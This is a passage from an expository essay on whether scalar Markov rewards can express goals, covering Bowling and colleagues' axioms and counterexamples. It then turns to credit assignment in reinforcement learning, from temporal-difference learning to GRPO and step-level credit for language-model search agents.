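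When $\gamma(t)$ is less than 1, a step in front reduces the value of whatever follows, and the unequal weights account for this. Let $A$ have utility 10 and $B$ utility 4, and let the step have reward 1 and discount factor 0.9. With the step in front, $A$ is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and $B$ is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The left side of the formula is (10 + 0.9 × 4)/1.9 and the right side is (4.6 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9. Both equal 13.6/1.9, or about 7.2.

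Temporal γ-indifference in effect allows adding the same first step to two futures to shrink the difference between them, but not to reverse it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier proposed a "memoryless" axiom, under which adding the same first step to two futures never changes which is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, the two requirements are equivalent if the discount factor may be any positive number. Temporal γ-indifference also keeps the discount factor from exceeding 1.

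The proof of their theorem takes only a few lines. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and define the reward of a step as the utility of the history that consists of that step alone, so $r(t) = u(t)$. Now apply the axiom with any history $h$ as $A$ and the empty history as $B$. Since independence lets us average utilities, the axiom becomes:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}u(t \cdot h) = \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}r(t) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}u(h)$$

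Multiplying both sides by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This rule gave the values 10, 9 and 8.1 in the three-state example. The theorem's converse also holds, so a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and discount factor express it this way. The reward is unique except for its unit, because the utility of the empty history fixes the zero point.

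### A goal that needs memory

Before this theorem, Abel and colleagues had approached the question through behaviour. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, using only a Markov reward. One way to specify the task is to list the policies she would accept. The reward must then give all of these policies the highest return and every other policy a lower one.

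A simple case where a goal cannot be written as one reward has two states, left and right, with two actions in each. Every action takes the agent to the other state. Alice wants the agent to use different actions in the two states but does not mind which action it uses in which state. Policy 12 takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. Alice accepts policies 12 and 21 but not 11 or 22.

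No Markov reward can express this. A policy's return is the sum of two amounts, one set by its action in the left state and the other by its action in the right state. Together, policies 12 and 21 use each action once in each state, and so do 11 and 22. The acceptable pair therefore has the same total return as the unacceptable pair, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones.

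The goal is coherent, but it violates temporal γ-indifference because the agent's first action reverses the ranking of what follows. If the agent took action 1 on the left, it should now take action 2, and if it took action 2, it should now take action 1.

Adding memory to the state solves this. If the state includes the agent's previous action, the reward can be 1 whenever the current action is different and 0 otherwise. The first step has no previous action to compare, so with a discount factor of 0.9, policies 12 and 21 have a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while 11 and 22 have a return of 0. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) extends the state in a similar way. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent, so the designer can keep the memory and send only the reward. But if the agent sees only its present state,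 the same action will sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, so the agent also needs the memory to predict the reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with the first study of rewards that depend on an agent's whole history. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an early method in which the designer writes the rewarded behaviour as a formula about past states, and an algorithm works out what the state must record. A reward machine similarly uses a small automaton to track events and set the reward. For the robot with the letter, adding one yes-or-no entry to the state is enough, and this only doubles the number of states. A goal that depends on every detail of the past would need a state that stores the entire history. The reward would then technically be Markov, but the agent would never be in the same state twice and could learn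 little from experience.

Abel and colleagues also tested how often a Markov reward falls short. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. In another of their examples, Alice accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce the same histories, so this goal breaks the assumption that connects goals to policies, and more memory would not help.

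### A limit on the average

In a constrained problem, the agent must maximise the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of another at or above a limit. Bowling and colleagues show with a small example how this can break independence. The agent acts twice, going left (L) or right (R) each time, and the expected total of the second reward must be at least 0.

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
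|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even gamble between RL and RR has an expected main reward of 0.5 and an expected second reward of 0, so it just meets the limit. Getting LL for certain gives a higher main reward, but its second reward of −1 breaks the limit. The gamble is therefore better under this goal.

Replacing each option with an even chance of that option or RR turns the gamble into a one-quarter chance of RL and a three-quarters chance of RR, with an expected main reward of 0.25 and an expected second reward of 0.5. The alternative becomes an even chance of LL or RR, with expected rewards of 0.5 and 0. Both now meet the limit, so the alternative is better under this goal because its expected main reward is higher. Mixing both options with the same third one has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

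Whether LL is acceptable depends on how well the agent would have done if the gamble had turned out differently, and no number assigned to LL alone can contain that information. More memory would not fix this, because the problem is not the order of steps.

### A penalty for variance

Goals that involve risk are harder to classify. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total reward minus a penalty for variance, which measures how widely the totals spread.

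Suppose the two possible first rewards are equally likely and the penalty is 4 times the variance. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If it instead chooses whichever reward it didn't receive first, its total is always 1, so it scores 1. The best choice therefore depends on the earlier reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to temporal γ-indifference and point out that adding the earlier reward to the state overcomes it.

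That recovers the best policy in this example, but the penalty also violates independence. Under the same rule, a certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 0 scores 0, so the agent prefers the 1. Independence requires the same preference after each is mixed evenly with a certain 0. But an even chance of 1 or 0 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5, and the agent prefers the certain 0. No scalar utility can reproduce that ranking, with or without memory.

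An agent can show ordinary caution without such a rule by maximising the expected square root of its total reward. A certain 5 is then worth about 2.24, while an even chance of 11 or nothing is worth about 1.66, although its average of 5.5 is higher. Because this is an expected utility, it satisfies the first four axioms. It breaks only the fifth, since the first unit of reward adds 1 to the square root and the second adds 0.41. A Markov reward can express this kind of caution if the state includes the agent's running total.

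### The case that the hypothesis is false

Skalse and Abate took examples like these as a disproof in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, and worked the argument out for three classes of task in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). They require a reward to reproduce the goal's ranking of all policies, including the bad ones, because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment and the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies it does find. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markov reward would suffice for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

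The first class is tasks with several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that if some scalar Markov reward reproduces the required ranking of policies, then a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Many natural rules are not weighted sums, such as judging each policy by its worst objective. Suppose one policy has expected returns of 10 and 0 on two objectives, another has 0 and 10, and a third has 5 and 5. This rule ranks the third policy highest. Under any fixed weights, however, the third policy's score is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

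This goal also violates independence. The rule ranks the first two policies as equally bad but ranks a coin toss between them higher, because the toss has expected returns of 5 and 5. A strict order of priority, such as safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker, violates continuity instead, as does the passenger's refusal to accept any chance of injury.

The second class is risk-averse tasks. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have a return that is a curved function of the original return, such as its square root, across all conceivable sequences of states and actions. They acknowledge that such a reward can exist in an environment shaped like a tree, where each state reveals the path that led to it. This fits the square-root example, where the obstacle was missing memory. The theorem is strong evidence against using Markov rewards to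 express risk aversion, but not against using scalar rewards that depend on history.

The third class is modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start", which doesn't require the agent ever to return. In any one environment, the designer can list the states from which there is no way back and penalise entering them. But no ordinary reward works in every environment, because the same sequence of states and actions may leave a way back in one environment and not in another. Such a goal is not a preference over histories, so it doesn't meet Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal, and the axioms don't apply to it.

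Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, examined what a vector reward could add. For example, the goal might be to use different actions in the two states, with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 gives a reward of (0, 0) and action 2 gives (1, −1), and a policy is acceptable if its first return is at least 2 and its second at least −8. Policy 11, which uses action 1 in both states, has returns of (0, 0) and fails the first threshold, while policy 22 has (10, −10) and fails the second. Policies 12 and 21 pass both, with returns of roughly (4.7, −4.7) and (5.3, −5.3).

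Miura proves that this always works for deterministic policies, provided that the goal treats two policies alike whenever they lead to the same expected, discounted visits to each state and action. In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are those expected visits, and each deterministic policy is a corner of the shape that all the points fill. A flat cut can separate any corner from the others. Each number in the vector reward, together with its threshold, makes one such cut, so the designer needs at most one number for each unacceptable policy.

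In the same example, suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start and then follows policy 11 or policy 22 throughout. Its expected returns are (5, −5), which pass both thresholds, although in every run it uses the same action in both states. A coin toss between two unacceptable policies therefore counts as acceptable, which again conflicts with independence. Miura acknowledges that goals of this kind break that axiom. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about multi-objective goals in general, arguing that a vector reward expresses more than a scalar only by expressing preferences that violate at least one axiom.

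The two sides therefore disagree less about mathematics than about what counts as a goal. The hypothesis is a theorem if it covers only preferences that satisfy the five axioms, but it is false if it covers every ranking of policies that someone might want and allows only a Markov reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem settles the hypothesis on its own terms, but challenges the hypothesis on evolutionary grounds.

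### Whether it is irrational to break an axiom

A goal can break an axiom and still be rational, so the theorem is not enough to defend the hypothesis. Temporal γ-indifference is the easiest axiom to give up, since it is reasonable to want rest after a run and a run after a rest. The axiom specifies when a state contains enough information for a Markov reward, and it is a poor test of whether a goal makes sense.

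Independence is more contentious. The best-known example against it comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires the same preference each time. Bowling and colleagues answer evidence about human inconsistency by separating people's goals from how they act in pursuing them. This is a fair answer to slips and miscalculations, but less so to people who stand by their choices after someone explains the conflict.

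Bowling and colleagues' better argument concerns time. In the problem with the limit on the average, suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets RR or has to choose between LL and the gamble. Before the toss, the best plan is to take LL if the choice comes up. Once the choice comes up, LL by itself breaks the limit, so the same rule now favours the gamble. The agent must either abandon its plan or justify breaking the limit by citing an outcome that never happened. Bowling and colleagues find it much harder to reject the principle that unrealized possibilities should stop mattering than to reject independence itself.

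How convincing this is depends on what the average covers. If a company runs 1,000 such machines and the second reward measures their emissions against a shared allowance, about 500 of them will get RR, and their savings will offset the others' emissions. An average limit makes sense there because outcomes that don't occur on one machine do occur on others. But if the limit is meant to keep a single patient safe, an injury is just as bad even though a coin might have landed differently.

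Fairness raises a similar problem. A parent with one ticket and two children may think it equally good to give it to either child, but better to toss a coin. Defenders of independence can reply that getting the ticket by winning a toss and getting it by being the favourite are different histories. The parent's preference is then consistent with the axiom, but if the description of a history can include anything that matters to the chooser, the axiom rules out very little.

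The independence axiom also need not cover every kind of randomness. Developers often add a bonus for keeping a policy's actions random. This seems to conflict with the axiom, because the bonus makes a mixture of two equally good actions better than either action alone. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) removes the conflict by applying the axiom only to randomness from the environment, not to the agent's own random choices.

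Completeness is the hardest to defend as a condition of rationality. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on seemingly incomparable values, such as happiness and justice. They ask how one could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same currency. An agent facing such a choice might be indifferent, which can be tested by slightly improving one option. If a judge is indifferent between a harsh sentence and a lenient one, any small improvement to the lenient sentence, such as slightly lower costs, should make the judge prefer it. If it doesn't, the judge was not indifferent, and the two sentences may be incomparable.

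One argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its ranking can lose something of value. Suppose the judge replaces the improved lenient sentence with the harsh one, then replaces the harsh one with the original lenient sentence. Each exchange is permissible because the harsh sentence is neither better nor worse than either lenient one, but the judge ends up with something worse than at the start. The judge can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one already given up. This rule requires memory but not a complete ranking, so the argument does not show that incomplete preferences are irrational.

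A scalar reward cannot leave such a gap, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. The designer has to set an exchange rate between mercy and justice, even without believing that one exists, and the agent will act on that rate wherever it applies. The robot that treats one rescue as equal to three cans is a smaller example. An agent may still have to choose between incomparable options, but having to choose does not mean that one was better.

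### A suitable reward may be hard to find or to learn from

When a goal satisfies all five axioms, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing it, but the procedure requires someone to compare gambles over histories consistently, and it has to consider every possible step. If each observation is a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, there are about 10³⁰ possible observations.

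Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that takes the environment and the acceptable policies, and either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. A designer who can supply those inputs already knows how the agent ought to behave, which is often what the agent was supposed to find out. The designer also has to know which environment the agent will face. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that suits them all.

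They also deliberately leave out the process of learning. A reward can define a task, and it can provide what they call "bread crumbs" to help an agent learn it. These two functions can conflict. For example, a lock might open only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two buttons. A reward of 1 for opening it and 0 for everything else expresses the goal exactly, but an agent that presses buttons at random will open it about once in a million attempts. Until it does, every attempt earns 0, and the agent learns nothing about which buttons were right.

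One of their experiments shows how much the choice of reward can matter. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal square while avoiding a fire, and 35% of the time it slipped sideways. The usual reward paid 1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. Abel and colleagues compared it with a reward they had constructed from two acceptable, very cautious policies. Over 50 runs with each reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy from the constructed reward but fell slightly short of one with the usual reward. Abel and colleagues recognise that the comparison favoured the constructed reward because it already contained so much knowledge of the answer.

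## How one number assigns credit to many steps and parts

A reward can define a task exactly and still be hard to learn from, because one number often arrives after many decisions. A chess program that wins receives only the result, which doesn't identify which of its 40 moves won the game or which parts of the program produced those moves. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, called this the credit-assignment problem. He imagined a task that takes a million decisions and asked whether a learner could give each decision a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only if the decisions were largely independent, and that machines built that way were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

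Minsky's example of failure was a program by Friedberg that was meant to write other programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and recorded which ones worked. When a program worked, its instructions became more likely to appear in the same positions again. Friedberg's program solved a few very simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times longer than chance would have. Minsky concluded that credit for a working program should go to groups of instructions that do a job together, since a single instruction is useful only with others.

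Temporal credit assignment is working out which steps led to a result, and structural credit assignment is working out which parts of the agent did. Friedberg's program failed at the structural kind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same reward has to be used for both, whereas bidding systems assign credit through payments between the parts.

### Correcting one prediction with the next

Temporal credit would be easy to assign if the agent knew the value of every state, because a good step is one that leaves the agent with more to expect than before. An agent that has only estimates can still compare them. Let $V(s)$ be its current estimate for state $s$. Before a step, it predicts a return of $V(S_t)$. After the step, it can make a better-informed prediction of the same return by adding the reward it has just received to the discounted estimate for the next state. The difference between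 the two predictions is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The step size $\alpha$ is the share of the error that the agent corrects in each update. In the three-state example, the agent passes through A, B and C and receives a reward of 10 for leaving C, with a discount factor of 0.9. If all its estimates start at 0 and the step size is 0.5, the first four passes go as follows.

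| Pass | Error on leaving A, B, C | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0, 4.5, 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.03, 4.5, 2.5 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.04, 3.38, 1.25 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

On the first pass, only C's estimate changes. On the second, leaving B leads to C, which now has an estimate of 5, so the error at B is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and B's estimate rises to 2.25. A's estimate first changes on the third pass, because B's estimate is then above 0. With more passes, the estimates approach the true values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and the errors shrink toward 0. The agent still receives 10 every time it leaves C, but once the estimates predict that reward, it no longer changes them.

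The agent could instead wait until the end of the run and use the whole return. A would then move halfway to 8.1 on the first pass, reaching 4.05. The two methods are closely related. If the estimates stay fixed during the run, the gap between the return and the first prediction is the discounted sum of all the later errors:

$$G_t - V(S_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

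The equation holds because each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On the first pass, the sum for A is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Many methods compromise by shrinking the later errors by a further factor $\lambda$ at each step. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weight on the error two steps ahead falls from 0.81 to about 0.2, so A moves to 1.01 on the first pass.

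Learning from the whole return is faster here because nothing is random. If leaving C instead gave 0 or 20 with equal probability, the return from A would be either 0 or 16.2, and A's estimate would jump up or down after every run. The one-step method moves A towards 0.9 times the estimate for B, which already averages over many earlier runs. Early in training, however, that average is wrong, so the one-step method reduces noise but adds systematic error.

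Minsky describes a checkers program by Samuel that used a forerunner of this idea. The program compared its direct evaluation of a position with the evaluation it got by looking several moves ahead, and learned from the sign of the difference. It could therefore learn from every move as well as from the final result.

The subtraction in the temporal-difference error requires both predictions to be in the same unit. The can-collecting robot's estimate for a corridor can combine the cans at one end with the risk of a flat battery at the other. The robot then uses this combined figure to update its estimates for earlier states, without any record of what went into it. But temporal credit assignment does not by itself require a scalar reward, only consistent units over time, because an agent with a vector reward could calculate a separate error for each component.

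### One reward for every parameter

Knowing that a step was good does not determine how to change the numbers inside the agent, its parameters, of which a language model may have billions. Policy-gradient methods handle this structural problem by working out how the expected reward depends on the parameters $\theta$. If the agent produces a whole answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ and receives $R(y)$, its expected reward is:

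$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$$

Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the reward for any particular answer. The gradient, a list of slopes with one for each parameter, is therefore:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The second step uses the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. It turns a sum over every possible answer into an average that the agent can estimate by producing a few. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the version for a language model responding to a prompt $x$. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm becomes a sum:

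$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\cdot R(y)\Big]$$

For each token, the first factor is a direction that would make the token more likely, with a different slope for each parameter. Backpropagation computes these slopes by applying the chain rule backwards through the network. The second factor, $R(y)$, is the same for every token and every parameter, so the update multiplies every slope by the same number.

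The smallest possible agent is one unit that is on or off with equal probability. With the usual way of setting that probability, the slope is +0.5 when the unit was on and −0.5 when it was off. The update is the reward times the slope, so if the reward is 3 for on and 1 for off, the update is +1.5 after on and −0.5 after off. The average update is +0.5, so the unit gradually turns on more often.

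The updates pull in opposite directions because even the worse action earned a positive reward. Subtracting the average reward of 2 fixes this. The reward for being on becomes +1 and the reward for being off becomes −1, and multiplying by the slopes gives an update of +0.5 in both cases. The average update is the same as before, but the noise is gone. Researchers call the subtracted number a baseline. The difference between the reward and the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. Any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged.

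### Why a single objective makes the parts comparable

The gradient also provides an argument for a single currency. Suppose an agent has two parameters, one in the part that recognises objects and one in the part that moves an arm. Near their current settings, the expected reward rises by 3 for each unit of increase in the recognition parameter and falls by 1 for each unit of increase in the arm parameter. Raising the first by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 then adds about 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. The two parts do different jobs, but both contributions are amounts of expected reward, so they add up:

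$$\Delta J \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i$$

One objective has one gradient, and for a small step of fixed length, moving along the gradient increases the objective fastest.

Suppose a second objective has slopes of −1 and +2 for the same two parameters. Raising both parameters by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the first objective and 0.01 to the second. Raising the recognition parameter by 0.005 and the arm parameter by 0.013, a step of nearly the same length, adds 0.002 to the first and 0.021 to the second. Both steps improve both objectives, so choosing the better one requires deciding how much of one objective is worth a given amount of the other. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, any small step that helps one objective harms the other.

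This argument is stronger than the one based on the bottleneck at the muscles because it applies even when the parts never compete for control. But it shows only that an agent needs some exchange rate between objectives to pick one best update. The agent could still receive several rewards, learn a separate value function for each, and combine them only when it changes the policy.

### What a shared reward costs

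Using one number for every part has a drawback, which a simple calculation can show. Suppose $n$ units switch on or off independently, each with probability one half, and the reward is the number of units that are on. Turning on any one unit therefore raises the reward by 1. We can estimate this effect by comparing the average reward over trials in which the unit was on with the average over trials in which it was off.

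The other $n-1$ units keep changing in the meantime. A unit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of 1/4, so together the others add noise with a variance of $(n-1)/4$ to every reward. With $N$ trials, about half fall into each group. The variance of the difference between the two averages is:

$$\frac{(n-1)/4}{N/2} + \frac{(n-1)/4}{N/2} = \frac{n-1}{N}$$

The standard error, the typical size of the estimation error, is the square root of this. For a standard error of 0.25, a quarter of the effect, $N$ must be about $16(n-1)$, which is 144 trials for 10 units and 1,584 for 100. If each unit received its own contribution as a separate signal, two trials would be enough, one with the unit on and one with it off.

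The same 1,584 trials can be used to estimate the effects of all 100 units, because the same rewards can be compared with each unit's record of being on or off. Learning can also begin long before the estimates are precise. After 99 trials, the standard error is 1, as large as the effect, but about 84% of the units would have an estimate with the right sign. An update based on those estimates would probably raise the reward.

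A more careful experiment can need even fewer trials. If a designer can hold all the other units fixed, they can run one baseline trial and then flip each unit in turn, which measures all 100 effects exactly in 101 trials. This works only if nothing else varies. It also misses the effects of combinations, the difficulty that made Friedberg's program fail. If the reward is 1 only when 20 particular units are all on, flipping one unit almost never changes the reward.

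In a neural network, the noise comes from the choices that the agent samples, so $n$ counts those choices rather than the parameters. In a language model, the choices are tokens. The parameters do not act as separate random units because backpropagation computes exactly how each one affected the probability of a choice. Tokens are not independent, since each one depends on those before it, but the calculation still suggests why learning from long answers with a single grade each takes many samples.

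### Thousands of tokens with the same advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The scores of 0.75 and −0.25 in the earlier example, where one of four answers was correct, are therefore advantages, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The original method also divides the scores by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.43 here, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, 0.5 here, and get 1.5 and −0.5.

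The division gives each group of answers its own exchange rate between reward and learning, so a one-point difference in reward does not count equally across prompts. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, although the best answer is barely better than the rest.

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, each one is average, so the rewards produce no signal. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this a central criticism of training on outcomes and notes that the tied reward is often zero, in which case learning stalls. With four answers per group, chance alone ties one group in eight when the success rate is 50%, and about 96% of groups when it is 1%, nearly all of them with four failures.

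*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, describes how long the answers have become. A school-level mathematics problem may take about 500 tokens, but DeepSeek's R1 averages about 23,000 on a set of hard competition problems. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If an agent makes one fatal mistake on turn 3 and does everything else well, GRPO penalises all of its turns equally.

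### Measuring the contribution of one step

The methods in Zhang's survey try to give different steps different credit. One approach stops an answer partway through and lets the model finish it several times. Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed when they start just before a step, but only 2 of 8 succeed when they start just after it. The estimated value falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step gets a credit of −0.5. This is the temporal-difference error again, with no reward at the step, no discounting, and values estimated by sampling rather than by a learned function. The sampling requires many extra attempts, so other methods train a "process reward model" to score each step directly. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes such models as recovering step-level feedback that training on outcomes alone discards.

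A step's score depends on what the step is compared with. Zhang defines credit as the difference in expected reward between the action the agent took and a specified alternative, starting from the same state and continuing under the same conditions. If a researcher can restore that state exactly, repeated trials of both actions give an unbiased estimate. Feeding the earlier text back into the model may not restore it, because the web page or database the agent was using may have changed. Zhang therefore treats scores from critics, process reward models and model judges as proxies unless someone has checked them against real continuations.

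A log of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped. Suppose a hidden feature is present on a page half the time. An agent presses button 1 when the feature is present and button 2 when it is absent, and it always succeeds. In one possible case, button 1 always works and button 2 fails when the feature is present. In another, button 2 always works and button 1 fails when the feature is absent. Both cases produce the same log, but choosing button 1 over button 2 raises the average chance of success by one half in the first and lowers it by one half in the second. Zhang uses an abstract version of this example to prove that no method could tell the two cases apart from the log alone. More detailed credit therefore requires more information, from experiments, extra records or a judge, and cannot come from a better way of dividing up the final reward.

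### Credit for individual searches

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) shows what happens when that extra information is available. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They constructed 14,000 training questions and recorded the facts each one required and the passages containing them. One question asks for the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174, so the model has to identify the king, then his father, then the father's dynasty.

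Training used GRPO with five attempts per question. The outcome reward was F1, a score for how far the words of the agent's answer overlap with those of the correct one. Huang and colleagues then tested three ways to measure the progress of a search:

- Coverage is the share of the required facts for which the agent has found the supporting passages.
- Coverage with dependencies counts a fact only after the agent has also found the facts it depends on. An agent that has found the king and the dynasty but not the father has a coverage of 2/3, but only 1/3 under this stricter rule.
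- Answer match becomes 1 once the correct answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text.

In every case, a search earned credit only for new progress, so finding the same passage twice earned nothing the second time.

They used each measure in two ways. In the scalar version, they added a quarter of the total progress to the outcome reward and applied the resulting advantage to every token the agent wrote. In the local version, they kept the outcome advantage and added separate credit to the words of the search query that made the progress. They calculated this credit by comparing searches at the same step across the five attempts. If only one of the five searches found something new, it received a credit of about 1.79 and the others received −0.45, before further scaling. The table shows the average F1 on 3,197 questions from seven public test sets. Training on the outcome alone scored 51.25%.

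| Measure of progress | Scalar bonus | Local credit |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

Local credit for coverage scored 3.09 points higher than the outcome reward alone, and 4.81 points higher on questions that require several linked facts. The three scalar bonuses scored too close to rank, but local credit was ahead for every measure.

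The two versions also differ in how strongly they change the model, and Huang and colleagues did not match them for this, so another of their experiments is more informative. They kept the amounts of local credit for coverage but shuffled them among searches at the same step for the same question. The average fell from 54.34 to 52.22, slightly below the scalar bonus. A random shuffle leaves some credits in place by chance, so misplacing all of them may lower the average further. For answer match, shuffling reduced the score to 50.39, below the score with no search credit.

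Local credit did more than fill in for missing outcome signals. In a sample of 768 groups of attempts from training, 332 had tied answer scores, so the outcome gave them no advantage. Coverage credit scored 52.07 when restricted to tied groups and 54.02 when restricted to the other groups, which suggests that breaking ties was not its main benefit.

On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, with hardly more searches per question. But when Huang and colleagues compared questions with the same coverage, the agent trained with local credit was not consistently better at answering them. Training improved searching, the behaviour that received the credit, but there is less evidence that it improved how the agent used what it found. The study covers one model and one search system, and its results on the public test sets influenced development decisions, so the exact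 gains may not carry over to other agents.

The local credit supplemented the outcome reward but could outweigh it on a particular query. A different drawback of the scalar bonus is that it changes which attempts count as better. In a check on saved attempts, the bonus reversed the order of 0.57% of pairs with unequal answer scores when it used coverage with dependencies, and 1.49% when it used answer match. Giving the bonus as much weight as the answer would have raised these figures to 1.99% and 3.90%.

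### How much information a reward contains

The concern that a final result contains too little information is as old as the credit-assignment problem. Minsky quotes Newell's doubt that a program could learn chess in any reasonable time from wins, losses and draws alone. A reward of 1 or 0 provides at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and less when the result is predictable. At a success rate of 1%, each attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average. For the lock that random presses open once in a million attempts, each attempt provides about 0.00002 bits.

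Even a full bit of feedback may not be about the task. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a label marking which of two answers is better can be highly unpredictable and still contain almost no information about reward, as when an inattentive rater picks at random.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies the estimate to real training runs. A run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 answers to each provides at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained on 5.3 million answers, received at most 5.3 million bits. Supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict every token of an example, may provide a thousand times more information per token. If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. The lab tested this with LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and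 trains a small set of additional ones. On mathematics problems, even the smallest version, with about 3 million additional parameters, performed as well as training all 8 billion of the model's original parameters.

Morris and colleagues went much further, training only 13 parameters (26 bytes) in a model with about 7 billion. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of 13 parameters reached only 83%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper also quotes a baseline of 88.2% from another group's evaluation of the same model. But across six tests, most of them harder, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training the whole model raised it to 55.2%.

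Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning succeeds with so little information because the reward separates relevant features of an answer from irrelevant ones. Over many attempts, features that affect success correlate with high rewards, and irrelevant features average out. A worked example in supervised learning doesn't mark which features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the mathematics. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, similarly argues that learning to predict text supplies a great deal of information, most of it irrelevant to any particular task, whereas the few bits in a reward are all about success. According to the essay, strong gains can appear after as few as ten updates.

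The essay also explains that this works only for a model that is already capable, because a few bits can select among things the model sometimes does but cannot teach it a language from scratch. Older game-playing programs had to learn everything from rewards, and they needed enormous numbers of games. Newell's doubt therefore still applies to a learner that starts with nothing, but large language models avoid the problem by learning most of what they know in another way.

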